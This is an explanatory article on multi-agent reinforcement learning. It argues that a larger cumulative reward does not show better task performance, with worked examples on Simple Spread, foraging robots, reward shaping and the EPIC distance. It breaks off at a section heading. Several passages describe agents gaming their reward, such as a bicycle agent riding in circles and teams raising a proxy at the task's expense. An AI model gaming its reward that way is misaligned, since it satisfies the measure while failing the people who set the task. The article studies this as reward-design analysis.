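# Does a higher cumulative reward mean better task performance? Comparing reward functions for multi-agent learning

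## Reward, return and task performance in teams of learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents (robots, characters in a simulation, copies of a language model) that act in the same environment. The agents try actions, receive a number called a reward after each step, and adjust their behaviour to increase the total reward. A designer writes the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers, and more than one rule is nearly always plausible for the same task. Researchers therefore compare reward functions, and some support their choice with a proof that it gives the larger expected cumulative reward.

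*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) contains two reward functions whose cumulative totals can be ranked without knowing how the agents behave. Language-model agents answer questions over several rounds, each revising its answer after seeing a peer's. Each answer receives a score between 0 and 1 based on the correct answer. Let s be an agent's score after the current round and s′ its score after the previous one. One candidate reward is the improvement, s − s′. The other, which the paper adopts, averages the improvement and the new score: ½[(s − s′) + s]. The second reward equals the first plus s′/2, which is never negative, so its cumulative total is always at least as high.

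A reader who wants more questions answered correctly can't choose a training reward by comparing totals, because the same answers can earn different totals under different rewards. Suppose an agent starts out wrong, finds the right answer in round one and keeps it for three more rounds. It collects 1 under the improvement reward and 2.5 under the blend. The paper's argument for the blend is that improvement alone gives nothing to an agent that was right and stays right. That may well be a good argument, but it is about which behaviour earns reward and doesn't depend on the size of the total.

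### The Markov game

The usual model for such problems is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (Farina, 2024) credits it to Shapley's 1953 work. The environment draws a starting state s₀ from a fixed distribution. At every step each agent chooses an action, and these actions together form the joint action a. The environment then moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the joint action, and each agent receives a reward. A Markov game with one agent is the Markov decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning. When there are several agents, none controls the transition alone, so the same action by a robot can turn out well or badly depending on what its teammates do in that step.

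A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The policies of all the agents together make up the joint policy π, which is the formal name for the team's behaviour. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and J_R(π) is its expected value when reward function R scores joint policy π:

J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

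Discounting substantially reduces the weight of late rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward at the last step of a 25-step episode is multiplied by 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. The discounted return therefore favors early success, even when the task is judged only by where the team ends up.

Under a shared reward, every agent receives the same number, based on what the team achieved. Under an individual reward, each agent receives a number for its own actions or results. Designers can also use a difference reward, which pays each agent for its measured contribution to the team's score. When rewards are individual, each agent has its own J, and researchers must choose whether to add or average these values to get a single cumulative reward for the team.

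A joint policy is an equilibrium if no single agent can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. A game can have several equilibria of very different quality. The climbing game is a small example that Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, used as a test. Two agents choose among three actions each and both receive the number in the cell:

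| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The cells worth 11 and 7 are both equilibria. A pair that has settled on 7 cannot easily leave it, because both agents get −30 if agent 1 alone tries C or agent 2 alone tries A. Over the benchmark's 25 repetitions, a pair that stays at 7 earns an undiscounted return of 175, when 275 was available.

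So what a team ends up doing depends on the learner (the training algorithm, its settings and its budget) as well as the reward function. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar concept, the "learning context", which consists of an algorithm, its settings, and an environment that is complete except for a reward function. Training with a reward function R produces a policy, written here as L(R). Runs with different random seeds can produce different policies, so any statement about L(R) is about an average over runs.

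The task metric M(π) measures how well the team does the job and does not depend on the training reward. Booth and colleagues define theirs on the record of an episode, for instance 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it did not. M(π) is then the expected value over episodes. In this notation, the reader of the opening example wants to know whether M(L(R₁)) is larger than M(L(R₂)), but the proof concerns J_R₁ and J_R₂.

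The habit of reading return as performance comes from studies that compare algorithms. Papoudakis and colleagues, for example, rank nine algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks by their returns. This is reasonable because, on any one task, the reward function is the same for every algorithm. When a study compares reward functions instead, the returns no longer share a common scale.

### Covering landmarks

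A standard toy problem illustrates the gap between reward and task performance, and the rest of the discussion returns to it. *Simple Spread*, documented by the Farama Foundation, which maintains open-source environments for reinforcement learning, is a task in which three agents by default must cover three landmarks without colliding. Agents and landmarks start at random positions in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. Each agent sees the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents, and can move in four directions or stay put. An episode lasts 25 steps.

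The reward has two parts. For every landmark the environment takes the distance to the nearest agent, adds these up and gives all agents the negative of the sum. It also takes 1 from an agent for each other agent it collides with, which according to the source code that the Farama Foundation publishes means that their centres are less than 0.30 apart. A setting called local_ratio weights the two parts, and at its default of 0.5 agent i receives at each step

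rᵢ = −½ × (number of agents that i collides with) − ½ × (sum over landmarks of the distance to the nearest agent).

The documentation also includes an optional success condition that ends an episode early when every landmark has an agent within 0.1. This condition is a natural task metric. The three snapshots of a team below are scored by both the reward and this metric.

| Snapshot | Sum of nearest distances | Average reward per agent | Landmarks covered |
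|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses: an agent 0.12 from each landmark, no contact | 0.36 | −0.18 | 0 of 3 |
| One abandoned: two landmarks covered exactly, the third 0.50 from any agent, no contact | 0.50 | −0.25 | 2 of 3 |
| Crowded: an agent 0.05 from each landmark, two agents in contact | 0.15 | −0.41 | 3 of 3 |

The reward order is the exact reverse of the coverage order. One can object that the task also asks agents to avoid collisions, so the crowded team has not really done it. Fair enough, but then contact belongs in the metric, and under a metric that demands full coverage with no contact all three snapshots fail equally while the reward still separates them. The numbers for a better metric are already at hand, since the source code has an evaluation function that reports occupied landmarks and collisions apart from the reward. (It counts each agent as colliding with itself, so anyone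 who uses it should subtract one collision per agent per step.)

The official reward still has the right optimum. Its highest possible value is 0, and a team that earns 0 has an agent exactly on every landmark and no agents touching, which is complete success at the task. The reward and the metric are therefore consistent for perfect teams, but they diverge for the imperfect teams that training mostly produces.

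### Why not train on success itself?

Success is rare at the start of training, so a reward for success alone gives a learner little to adjust to. When three agents are placed in the square at random, the discs of radius 0.1 around them cover at most 2.36% of its area, so all three landmarks fall inside with a probability of at most 0.0236³, about one start in 76,000. Wandering for 25 steps improves the odds, but a team that received 1 for full coverage and 0 otherwise would still receive only zeros in a great many episodes. The distance reward gives a different number for nearly every move.

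Booth and colleagues describe this as normal. A reward function that matches the task metric exactly is often sparse (zero almost everywhere), so designers replace it with a denser one. Most of the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had arrived at theirs by trial and error. Language models now do some of this work. *CRAFT* (2025), a system for training teams of robots, prompts a language model to write a new reward function, given one that has failed and advice on how to improve it.

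Measurement is a separate obstacle. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) hold that one would ideally optimise the performance of the whole system directly, but that this is often hard to measure while the robots are running. The robots therefore work from estimates of utility. Economists call whatever the estimate omits but the final evaluation includes an externality, and Gerkey and Matarić warn that its effects can be catastrophic. During training, a team may even learn to raise the estimate at the expense of the task, which is known as reward hacking.

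Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis does not make M redundant, even where it holds. The hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which this is true. Preferences over histories of events must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and a fifth, which fixes how much a preference between two futures shrinks when the same event comes before both. If and only if all five hold, some reward that depends only on the latest event, with a suitable discount, ranks histories as the preferences do. The result covers the case where the goal is a designer's and the learner is a separate agent, but it shows only that such a reward function exists, and the designer may have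 written a different one.

Experiments with trained teams also show that a higher cumulative reward can accompany worse task performance. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a task in which agents need a key to open their doors, and an agent that has opened its own door has to drop the key for the others. The normal reward has one part for individual success and another for collective success. When the experimenters trained agents on the individual part alone, collective success disappeared. Yet these agents settled at a higher percentage of the cumulative reward, so they would look like the better team on a plot of return.

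### Balch's separation of task from reward

Roboticists drew this distinction long before deep learning. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch observed that many reinforcement-learning studies treat performance, task and reward as the same thing, and argued that for robot teams they are often quite different and "must be treated separately". A robot may be unable to sense how well the team is doing, the reward may come too late to learn from, and the result may depend on teammates the robot cannot control.

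He also proposed one taxonomy for tasks and another for rewards. *Fostering Cooperation among Intelligent Machines* (Rocha, 2002) sets out both in full. The task taxonomy covers the time allowed, the criterion to optimise (performance over a finite period, averaged over the whole future, or discounted), whether the job is to move objects or the robots themselves, limits on resources, the kind of group movement, and what the robots can do and sense. Landmark covering is a fixed-time task of moving robots apart. Because the taxonomy treats discounting as a property of the task, a designer who picks γ to make training stable also changes the task. The reward taxonomy has five axes.

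| Axis | Possible values | Balch's shared foraging reward | Landmark-covering reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | the robot's own sensors, an outside agent, or both | internal | external (the simulator computes it) |
| Relation to performance | tied directly to it, or based on intuition about how good a state is | direct | intuition: closer is better |
| Time | immediate or delayed | delayed | immediate |
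| Continuity | discrete or continuous | discrete | continuous distances, discrete penalties |
| Locality | individual, identical for all, or a combination | identical for all | combination |

Balch's foraging experiment is more useful here than the taxonomies. Simulated robots, in teams of up to eight, had to find coloured objects and carry each one to the bin of the same colour. Balch trained teams with three reward functions and scored every team by the number of objects it delivered correctly in a timed trial. The individual reward was positive for a robot that had just delivered an object and negative otherwise. The shared reward used the same two values, but every robot got the positive one when any robot on the team delivered an object. A third, shaped reward added rewards for partial progress, such as picking up an object.

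The shared reward is at least as large as the individual one for every robot at every step, whatever the team does, because whenever a robot delivers an object, someone on the team has delivered one. The opening example had the same kind of inequality, but here task performance was measured. The teams trained on the shared reward delivered the fewest objects. The individual and shaped rewards gave statistically similar results, level with the best hand-coded team. This result comes from one task and one fairly simple learning algorithm, so it does not show that shared rewards are worse in general. The individual and shared rewards both favour deliveries, but the shared one probably makes learning harder, because a robot that wanders about uselessly still receives the positive value each time a teammate delivers.

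For a larger return under R₁ to end in a better team, then, a whole chain has to hold:

1. Inequality in return: J_R₁(π) ≥ J_R₂(π) for the joint policies that the proof covers.
2. Agreement about behaviour: when R₁ gives one joint policy a larger return than another, M is larger for it as well, at least among the policies that training might produce.
3. Successful learning: with the budget it actually has, the learner reaches a joint policy that scores well under R₁.
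4. Better task metric: M(L(R₁)) is larger than M(L(R₂)), on average over training runs.

A proof of the inequality shows only that one return is larger than the other. The reward function with the smaller return can still meet all the other conditions, as Balch's individually rewarded robots suggest.

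## Working out what a proof of higher cumulative reward shows

Suppose a paper proves that reward function A gives a higher cumulative reward than reward function B. Here π_A denotes L(A), the team trained on A, and π_B denotes L(B). The proof could establish any of the first four statements below, but the reader wants proof of the fifth.

- (a) Any given team earns at least as much under A as under B: J_A(π) ≥ J_B(π) for every π.
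- (b) The best possible return under A is at least as high as the best possible return under B.
- (c) When each team keeps its own training reward as the scale, A's team earns more: J_A(π_A) > J_B(π_B).
- (d) When A is the scale for both teams, A's team earns more: J_A(π_A) > J_A(π_B).
- (e) A's team does the task better: M(π_A) > M(π_B).

Statement (a) implies (b), because the best team under B earns at least as much under A as under B, and the best team under A earns at least as much as that. If the learner always finds the best team, (c) compares the same two best returns as (b). None of the four statements implies (e), as one small example shows.

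### A team that never finishes

Reward function B gives 10 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. The discount factor γ is 0.95. The goal is five steps away, so a team that heads straight for it travels during steps 0 to 4 and collects the 10 at step 5, for a return of 10 × 0.95⁵, or 7.74. A designer who finds B too sparse adds 1 for every step before the goal, which gives reward function A.

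The team that heads for the goal now collects five bonuses on the way, worth 1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁴ = 4.52, so its return is 12.26. A team that stays away from the goal forever collects 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A learner that maximises A therefore produces a team that never reaches the goal.

| Statement | Under A, or A's team | Under B, or B's team | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Any given team earns more under A | finishing 12.26, never finishing 20 | finishing 7.74, never finishing 0 | yes |
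| (b) The best return is higher under A | 20 | 7.74 | yes |
| (c) A's team earns more, each on its own scale | 20 | 7.74 | yes |
| (d) A's team earns more on A's scale | 20 | 12.26 | yes |
| (e) A's team succeeds more often | 0% | 100% | no |

A small enough bonus would have done no harm. With a bonus of c per step and a goal T steps away, finishing yields γᵀ × (10 − c/(1 − γ)) more reward than never finishing. This difference turns negative once c exceeds 0.5, whatever the distance. At c = 0.4, finishing still yields more, 9.55 compared with 8. But statement (a) is true at both c = 0.4 and c = 1, so a proof of it doesn't show whether the team will finish.

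Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reports that the extra reward for progress led the agent to ride in circles, collecting that reward without reaching the goal.

### Scoring both teams under A

Scoring both teams under one reward function is fairer in one respect, because the two numbers share a scale. But scoring them under A favours A's team by construction. If the learner has found the best team under A, then J_A(π_A) is at least J_A(π) for every π, including π_B. This holds for any B and any task. Scoring under B favours B's team in the same way. A's team, which never finishes, scores 20 under A, where B's team scores 12.26, but it scores 0 under B, where B's team scores 7.74.

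In practice, learning algorithms often fail to find the best team, so a team trained on reward function A can score lower on A than a team trained on B. That result would be worth reporting, because it would mean that training on B is the better way to get a high score on A.

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) remove the advantage a team has when it is scored with the reward it was trained on. They have a language model write reward programs for Overcooked-AI, a game in which agents prepare and deliver dishes together. During training, each program adds its own bonus to the game's sparse reward. The search then ranks the trained teams by the sparse return alone, so a program that gives large unearned bonuses raises its team's training return but not its ranking. Cross-scoring extends this approach by scoring each team on several rewards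 and task metrics.

### Constants, scaling and the number of agents

The bonus in the example changed behaviour because the team could choose how long the episode lasted. Where it can't, a constant is harmless. Adding c to every step of a task that never ends adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

to the return of every team, good or bad. In an episode with a fixed length of T steps the addition is c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), and again all teams get it. Over the 25 steps of Simple Spread, with γ = 0.95, an extra 1 per step raises every return by 14.45 and leaves the order of the teams alone.

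The order can change if the optional success condition is on, because it ends the episode at full coverage. The near-miss team from the earlier table hovers just out of range and gets −0.18 per step. With 15 steps left, each agent loses 2.7 in undiscounted reward by hovering, while moving in by another 0.02 ends the episode and stops the loss. With the extra 1 per step, which a designer might add just to avoid negative numbers on a plot, each agent gains 15 × 0.82 = 12.3 by hovering, and success stops the gain.

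The same asymmetry appears in Bowling and colleagues' theorem on the reward hypothesis. If preferences satisfy their five axioms, the reward that represents them is unique up to a positive scale factor. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant preserves the preferences, but adding a constant can change them, because they cover histories of different lengths.

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number k multiplies every return by k, so the ranking of teams stays the same. Learning may still change, for instance if the learner's step size suited the old scale. When agents have individual rewards, each reward can be multiplied by a different factor, and this can change which joint policy has the highest team total. Suppose joint policy A gives two agents returns of 1 and 5, and joint policy B gives them 2 and 3. A has the larger total, 6 against 5. Multiplying the first agent's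 reward by 10 gives B the larger total, 23 against 15. Yet each agent still ranks its own options as before, so the equilibria of the game are the same.

Rescaling returns to a common range doesn't make them measure task performance either. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained language models on mathematics problems under several reward systems and rescaled the rewards to compare the systems. Under one system, which used a separate model to grade the steps of each solution, training reward was highest when policy updates took about 44% of the computing budget, but accuracy on separate test problems was highest in a setting that used a larger share for updates. This evidence is modest, since the study used few training seeds and trained one agent at a time.

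With several agents, the total also depends on how many times the researcher counts the same event. Suppose a team of four scores one goal worth 10. Under a shared reward, each agent receives 10 and the sum is 40. If only the scorer receives the reward, the sum is 10. The shared sum is always four times the individual one, however many goals a team scores, so both sums rank teams in the same order. Proving that 40 exceeds 10 therefore shows only that the shared reward counts each goal once per agent. Averaging over agents leaves the same factor of four, with averages of 10 and 2.5. Balch's shared reward for foraging robots had this kind of advantage over his individual reward.

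*s³* (2026), a method for training groups of language-model agents, avoids the effect by basing the reward on the best outcome in the team. A team in which at least one agent reaches the correct final answer receives between 0.75 and 1, depending on how much of its text allowance it has used, and any other team receives 0. The paper does not sum rewards over agents because a larger team would then receive more simply for its size.

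*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) proves a related result about teams that share rewards. In some environments, an agent that does something rewarding is more likely to receive a reward if its team is larger. The chance that at least one teammate is in a rewarding state is 1 − ζⁿ⁻¹ for a team of n, where ζ is the chance that a given teammate is not in one. With ζ = 0.9, the chance is 10% for a pair and 61% for a team of ten. This property of the learning signal may help agents discover rewarding actions early in training, but it is not evidence that ten agents do the job better than two.

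### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to guide a learner without changing which behaviour is best in the end. Potential-based shaping does this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives every state a number, usually a higher one for more promising states. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps these extras add up to very little:

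Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials between the first and last states cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The team doesn't choose its starting state, so every joint policy gets the same shift.

In the five-step example, let Φ be minus the number of steps left to the goal, and 0 once the episode is over. The starting state has Φ = −5, so every return rises by 5. The return for finishing rises from 7.74 to 12.74. The return for standing still forever rises from 0 to 5, because the team receives 0.95 × (−5) + 5 = 0.25 at every step. Finishing gives a higher return than it did with the bonus of 1 per step, and it still beats standing still by 7.74, as in the original task.

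When an episode ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and depends on when and where the team ended it, so the designer must also set the potential of every end state to zero. The bonus of 1 per step breaks this rule. A constant potential of −20 would produce the bonus, since 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1. But with a zero potential for the end state, the formula gives a reward of 0 + 20 = 20 on the final step, which the designer left out. With that reward included, finishing earns 27.74 and never finishing earns 20, so the gap is again 7.74.

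A time limit causes a milder version of the problem because it cuts the sum off in an ordinary state. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), which applies potentials to whole learning algorithms, bounds the resulting loss. An algorithm that is optimal for the shaped reward over the first k steps falls short of the true optimum by at most 2γᵏ(φ_max + R_max × γ/(1 − γ)), where φ_max and R_max are the largest magnitudes of the potential and of the original reward. With φ_max = 5, R_max = 10 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 108 at k = 25, which is too loose to be useful for a return of 7.74. At k = 200 it is 0.014.

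For several agents, the important question is how shaping affects equilibria, and Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that it leaves them unchanged. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts the return of each of an agent's policies by the same −Φ(s₀), so its best response stays the same. This holds for every agent, whether one or all of them receive shaping, so no equilibrium appears or disappears. Shaping therefore can't remove a bad equilibrium, such as the one worth 7 in the climbing game.

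Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed that a shaped agent learns just like an unshaped one whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ(s), provided both have the same experiences and choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. Different initial estimates lead agents to try different actions first, and in the experiments this changed the joint policy they settled on. Shaping may therefore raise or lower the task metric, depending on how well Φ guides exploration. This effect does not depend on how much shaping adds to the return. Subtracting 1,000 from the potential of every state except the end states raises every return by 1,000 but gives no agent better guidance.

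Bahrpeyma's review splits the theory of shaping into two questions: when a solution to the shaped task also solves the original one, and when the shaped task is easier to learn. Researchers have good answers to the first but have done much less theoretical work on the second. One cannot answer either question by showing a larger return, which is why EPIC and STARC, two measures of the distance between reward functions, ignore potential-based shaping and positive scaling.

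### A published proof of higher return

Elhami Fard and Selmic (2022), in *Consensus of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, prove statement (a) for a family of distance rewards. Their agents move on a grid, and each has a desired position. At every step, an agent's reward is the negative of its remaining distance, which the paper measures in several ways. The Manhattan distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical offsets, the Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, and the Chebyshev distance is normally the larger of the two offsets. Manhattan distance is never smaller than Euclidean distance, and Euclidean is never smaller than Chebyshev. Because the rewards are negative distances, the order reverses, so the Chebyshev reward has the highest cumulative value and the Manhattan reward the lowest.

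The proofs compare the rewards for the same state and action, and the inequalities are correct for any given team. Elhami Fard and Selmic also conclude that a reward function with a smaller distance will improve the system's performance, with more correct actions and a lower error. This conclusion, statement (e), doesn't follow from the inequalities. If agents move one cell at a time along rows and columns, with no obstacles, the Manhattan distance is exactly the number of moves left. The Manhattan reward would then measure the remaining work most accurately, even though it has the lowest return.

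The paper's formula for the Chebyshev reward creates another problem. It takes the larger of −|Δx| and −|Δy|, where Δx and Δy are the offsets, and this equals minus the size of the *smaller* offset. The last column of the table below adds a reward function that is always zero.

| Agent's position | Manhattan reward | Euclidean reward | Chebyshev reward by the paper's formula | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
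| 3 columns and 4 rows from its target | −7 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| in the target's column, 9 rows away | −9 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| on its target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's Chebyshev formula already gives the maximum reward to an agent nine cells short of its target, so the agent gains nothing by going the rest of the way. The paper's final proposal is a combined reward that equals the largest of the others at each step. Since the Chebyshev reward is never lower than the rest, the combined reward is identical to it. A reward function that always returns 0 would give every team a cumulative reward at least as high as any of these functions does, although no agent could learn anything from it.

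The Euclidean reward may still train better teams than the Manhattan reward, but showing this would take an experiment with a task metric. The paper also finds that the cumulative reward falls when a malicious agent feeds its neighbours inaccurate information. Comparing cumulative reward with and without the malicious agent is fair as long as the reward function stays the same.

Other proofs about multi-agent rewards don't concern the size of the return. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that redistributes a sparse reward over agents and time steps, and proves that each policy update points in the same direction as it would under the original reward. This proof is about what the learner does with the reward, so it bears much more directly on the team's eventual behaviour.

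### Comparing two paths under the same reward

Comparing returns is sound when the reward function stays fixed and the behaviour varies. *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses such a comparison to explain its method. Many robots have to cross a grid to their own goals without colliding. Each robot receives −0.070 for a step towards its goal, −0.075 for stepping away or waiting before it reaches the goal, −0.5 for a collision and +3 for finishing. Robots that learn independently from this reward tend to get in each other's way, because a robot's reward doesn't reflect how its moves hinder its neighbours.

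Song and colleagues therefore give each robot (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times the best reward that its neighbours could still obtain, given the move it has just made. Because the second term uses the best obtainable reward rather than the one the neighbours actually obtain, their mistakes don't make the robot's reward fluctuate. This is reward shaping in the broad sense, but it doesn't have the potential form, so Devlin and Kudenko's guarantee doesn't cover it.

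In the paper's example, robot 1 can reach its goal by either of two paths, each three moves long. One of them blocks robot 2 and forces it to wait. Under the original reward, both paths give robot 1 an undiscounted return of −0.21, so it has no reason to avoid blocking robot 2. Under the new reward with α = ½, the non-blocking path still gives −0.21, but the blocking path gives −0.2475, which is half of robot 1's own −0.21 plus half of the −0.285 that robot 2 receives for three moves and one wait. The new reward therefore favours the non-blocking path by 0.0375.

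A reader who chose between the two reward functions by the size of the reward would choose the wrong one. The original gives −0.21 on both paths, and the new one gives at most −0.21 on either.

A theorem in the paper shows how an inequality between returns can be informative. Suppose that J_A(π) ≥ J_B(π) for every team π, and that the two returns are equal for the team π* that is best under A. Then π* is also best under B, because J_B(π*) = J_A(π*) ≥ J_A(π) ≥ J_B(π) for every π. In the theorem, A is one robot's new reward with α = ½, and B is half the combined original reward of that robot and the others, with the others treated as a single agent. The two returns are equal on any path without collisions, and the best path under A has none. So a robot that maximises its own new reward also maximises the group's combined original reward. The distance rewards of Elhami Fard and Selmic don't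 meet the equality condition, because an agent that waits nine rows from its target gets the best possible reward under the Chebyshev formula but −9 per step under the Manhattan one.

The theorem assumes that nobody reaches a goal during the interaction and that every move or wait carries the same penalty, which is only roughly true of the reward that Song and colleagues trained on. They also settled on α = 0.1675 instead of ½. The case for the method therefore depends on their tests, which measured success directly. The new reward raised the success rate from 64% to 89% on a 40 × 40 grid with 64 robots, and from 40% to 83% on an 80 × 80 grid with 128 robots. Both conditions used the same network, and each setting had 200 test cases. But the robots with the new reward went through several rounds of fine-tuning while Song and colleagues adjusted α, so extra training may account for part of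 the gain.

To adjust α, Song and colleagues changed it slightly and checked whether the cumulative reward went up. They define cumulative reward using the original reward. If the check follows that definition, it is sound, because every value of α is measured on the same scale. If they had used the new reward, the total could have changed with α even if every robot had followed the same path.

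## Checking whether two reward functions rank teams the same way

Suppose two agents have to cover two landmarks on a line, at 0 and 1. Team P's agents stand at −0.15 and 0.15, both near the first landmark. Team Q's agents stand at −0.2 and 1.2, one slightly beyond each landmark. A designer could reward closeness with the negative of either of two sums. The agent sum adds the distance from each agent to its nearest landmark, and the landmark sum adds the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent.

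| Reward per step | Team P | Team Q | Which team ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the agent sum | −0.30 | −0.40 | P |
| Minus the landmark sum | −1.00 | −0.40 | Q |

If both rewards also penalise collisions, with contact defined as in Simple Spread, neither team incurs the penalty, because P's agents are exactly 0.30 apart and a collision requires less than that. Two agents on the same landmark would incur it, so under both rewards the best possible team has one agent exactly on each landmark and scores 0. The two rewards have the same optimum but rank P and Q in opposite orders.

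The size of the rewards doesn't show how each function ranks the teams. For both teams here, the agent sum is at least as large as the landmark reward, so a designer who picked the larger reward would rank the team that abandons a landmark first. Adding a constant bonus to the landmark reward could make it the larger one without changing its ranking. The ranking matters because a learner compares behaviours under a single reward function.

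The disagreement affects training too. If P's right-hand agent moves to the empty landmark, the agent-sum reward falls from −0.30 to −0.65 at the halfway point before it recovers, while the landmark-sum reward improves with every step.

The same thing happens with trained agents. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports results for agents that were trained with five reward functions to defend simulated computer networks, then scored on the same ground-truth scale. In one setting, the mean episode rewards were 100, 75, −10.8, −646.9 and −662.4, and the corresponding ground-truth scores were 0.9, 0.9, 8.0, 3.2 and 3.8. The ground-truth scores neither rise nor fall consistently with the reward, so ranking the agents by reward would be misleading whether a high or a low ground-truth score is better.

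### What exact agreement requires

Two reward functions A and B rank teams the same way if, for every two teams, the one with the higher return under A also has the higher return under B, and teams that tie under one also tie under the other. This condition is strict. For example, suppose three teams have returns of 0, 10 and 4 under B. A fourth team tosses a shared coin at the start of each episode and plays as the second team with probability 0.4 and as the first otherwise. Its average return under B is 4, so it ties with the third team. If A ranks teams the same way, these two teams must also tie under A, so the third team's return under A must be 0.6 times the first team's plus 0.4 times the second's.

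Repeating this for other teams puts them all on one straight line:

J_A(π) = a × J_B(π) + b, with a > 0.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves, for one-step decisions, that if two reward functions rank all teams the same way, plotting one against the other gives a line with a positive slope. The converse also holds, since such a line preserves every comparison. The proof assumes that teams can mix behaviours. Agents without a shared source of randomness can form fewer mixtures, so two reward functions might rank every team those agents can form the same way without lying on a line.

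Sharing an optimum is a much weaker condition than ranking all teams the same way. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so its reward appears to be right. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

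### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues developed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to detect such differences without training a policy on each reward. EPIC takes two reward functions and returns a distance between 0 and 1. Here, one is the training reward R_A and the other is a reward R_M that represents the task, such as 1 on success and 0 otherwise.

The first step removes potential-based shaping from each reward. EPIC replaces R(s, a, s′) with the canonicalised reward

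C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. To see why this works, put in a pure shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and write m for the average potential. The four parts are

- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- −γm + Φ(s)
- −γ²m + γm

and they add up to 0. A constant c also vanishes, because c + γc − c − γc = 0.

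The second step is to draw many transitions from a coverage distribution, which the user also chooses, and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonicalised rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance.

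Gleave and colleagues then prove a bound on regret, the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. If π_M is the best policy for R_M and π_A the best for R_A, then

J_M(π_M) − J_M(π_A) ≤ 16 × K × ‖R_M‖₂ × (distance) / (1 − γ).

Here J_M is the return under R_M, ‖R_M‖₂ measures the typical size of that reward, and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the two policies make. The loss shrinks to 0 as the distance does, but the numerical bound is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.95, rewards of size 1 and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 3.2 × K. For 100 states and 4 actions, uniform coverage guarantees only that K is at most 40,000, which allows a loss of 128,000 even though every return lies between −20 and 20.

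The distance was more informative in an experiment where a simulated point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained policies on several learned rewards and scored each policy under the true reward. They added a reward called Mirage, which they designed to make the distance misleading. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal.

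| Training reward | Distance to true reward, random episodes | Distance, random and expert episodes mixed | Return under true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
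| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward went with a better return. Mirage had a smaller distance than any of them when measured on random episodes, which rarely reach the remote state, yet its policy was among the worst. The mixed episodes showed that Mirage differed from the true reward, because in them the agent often got around the wall and then wandered away. How far a small EPIC distance can be trusted therefore depends on how well the episodes used to measure it cover the possible states.

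### A trap with episodes that end

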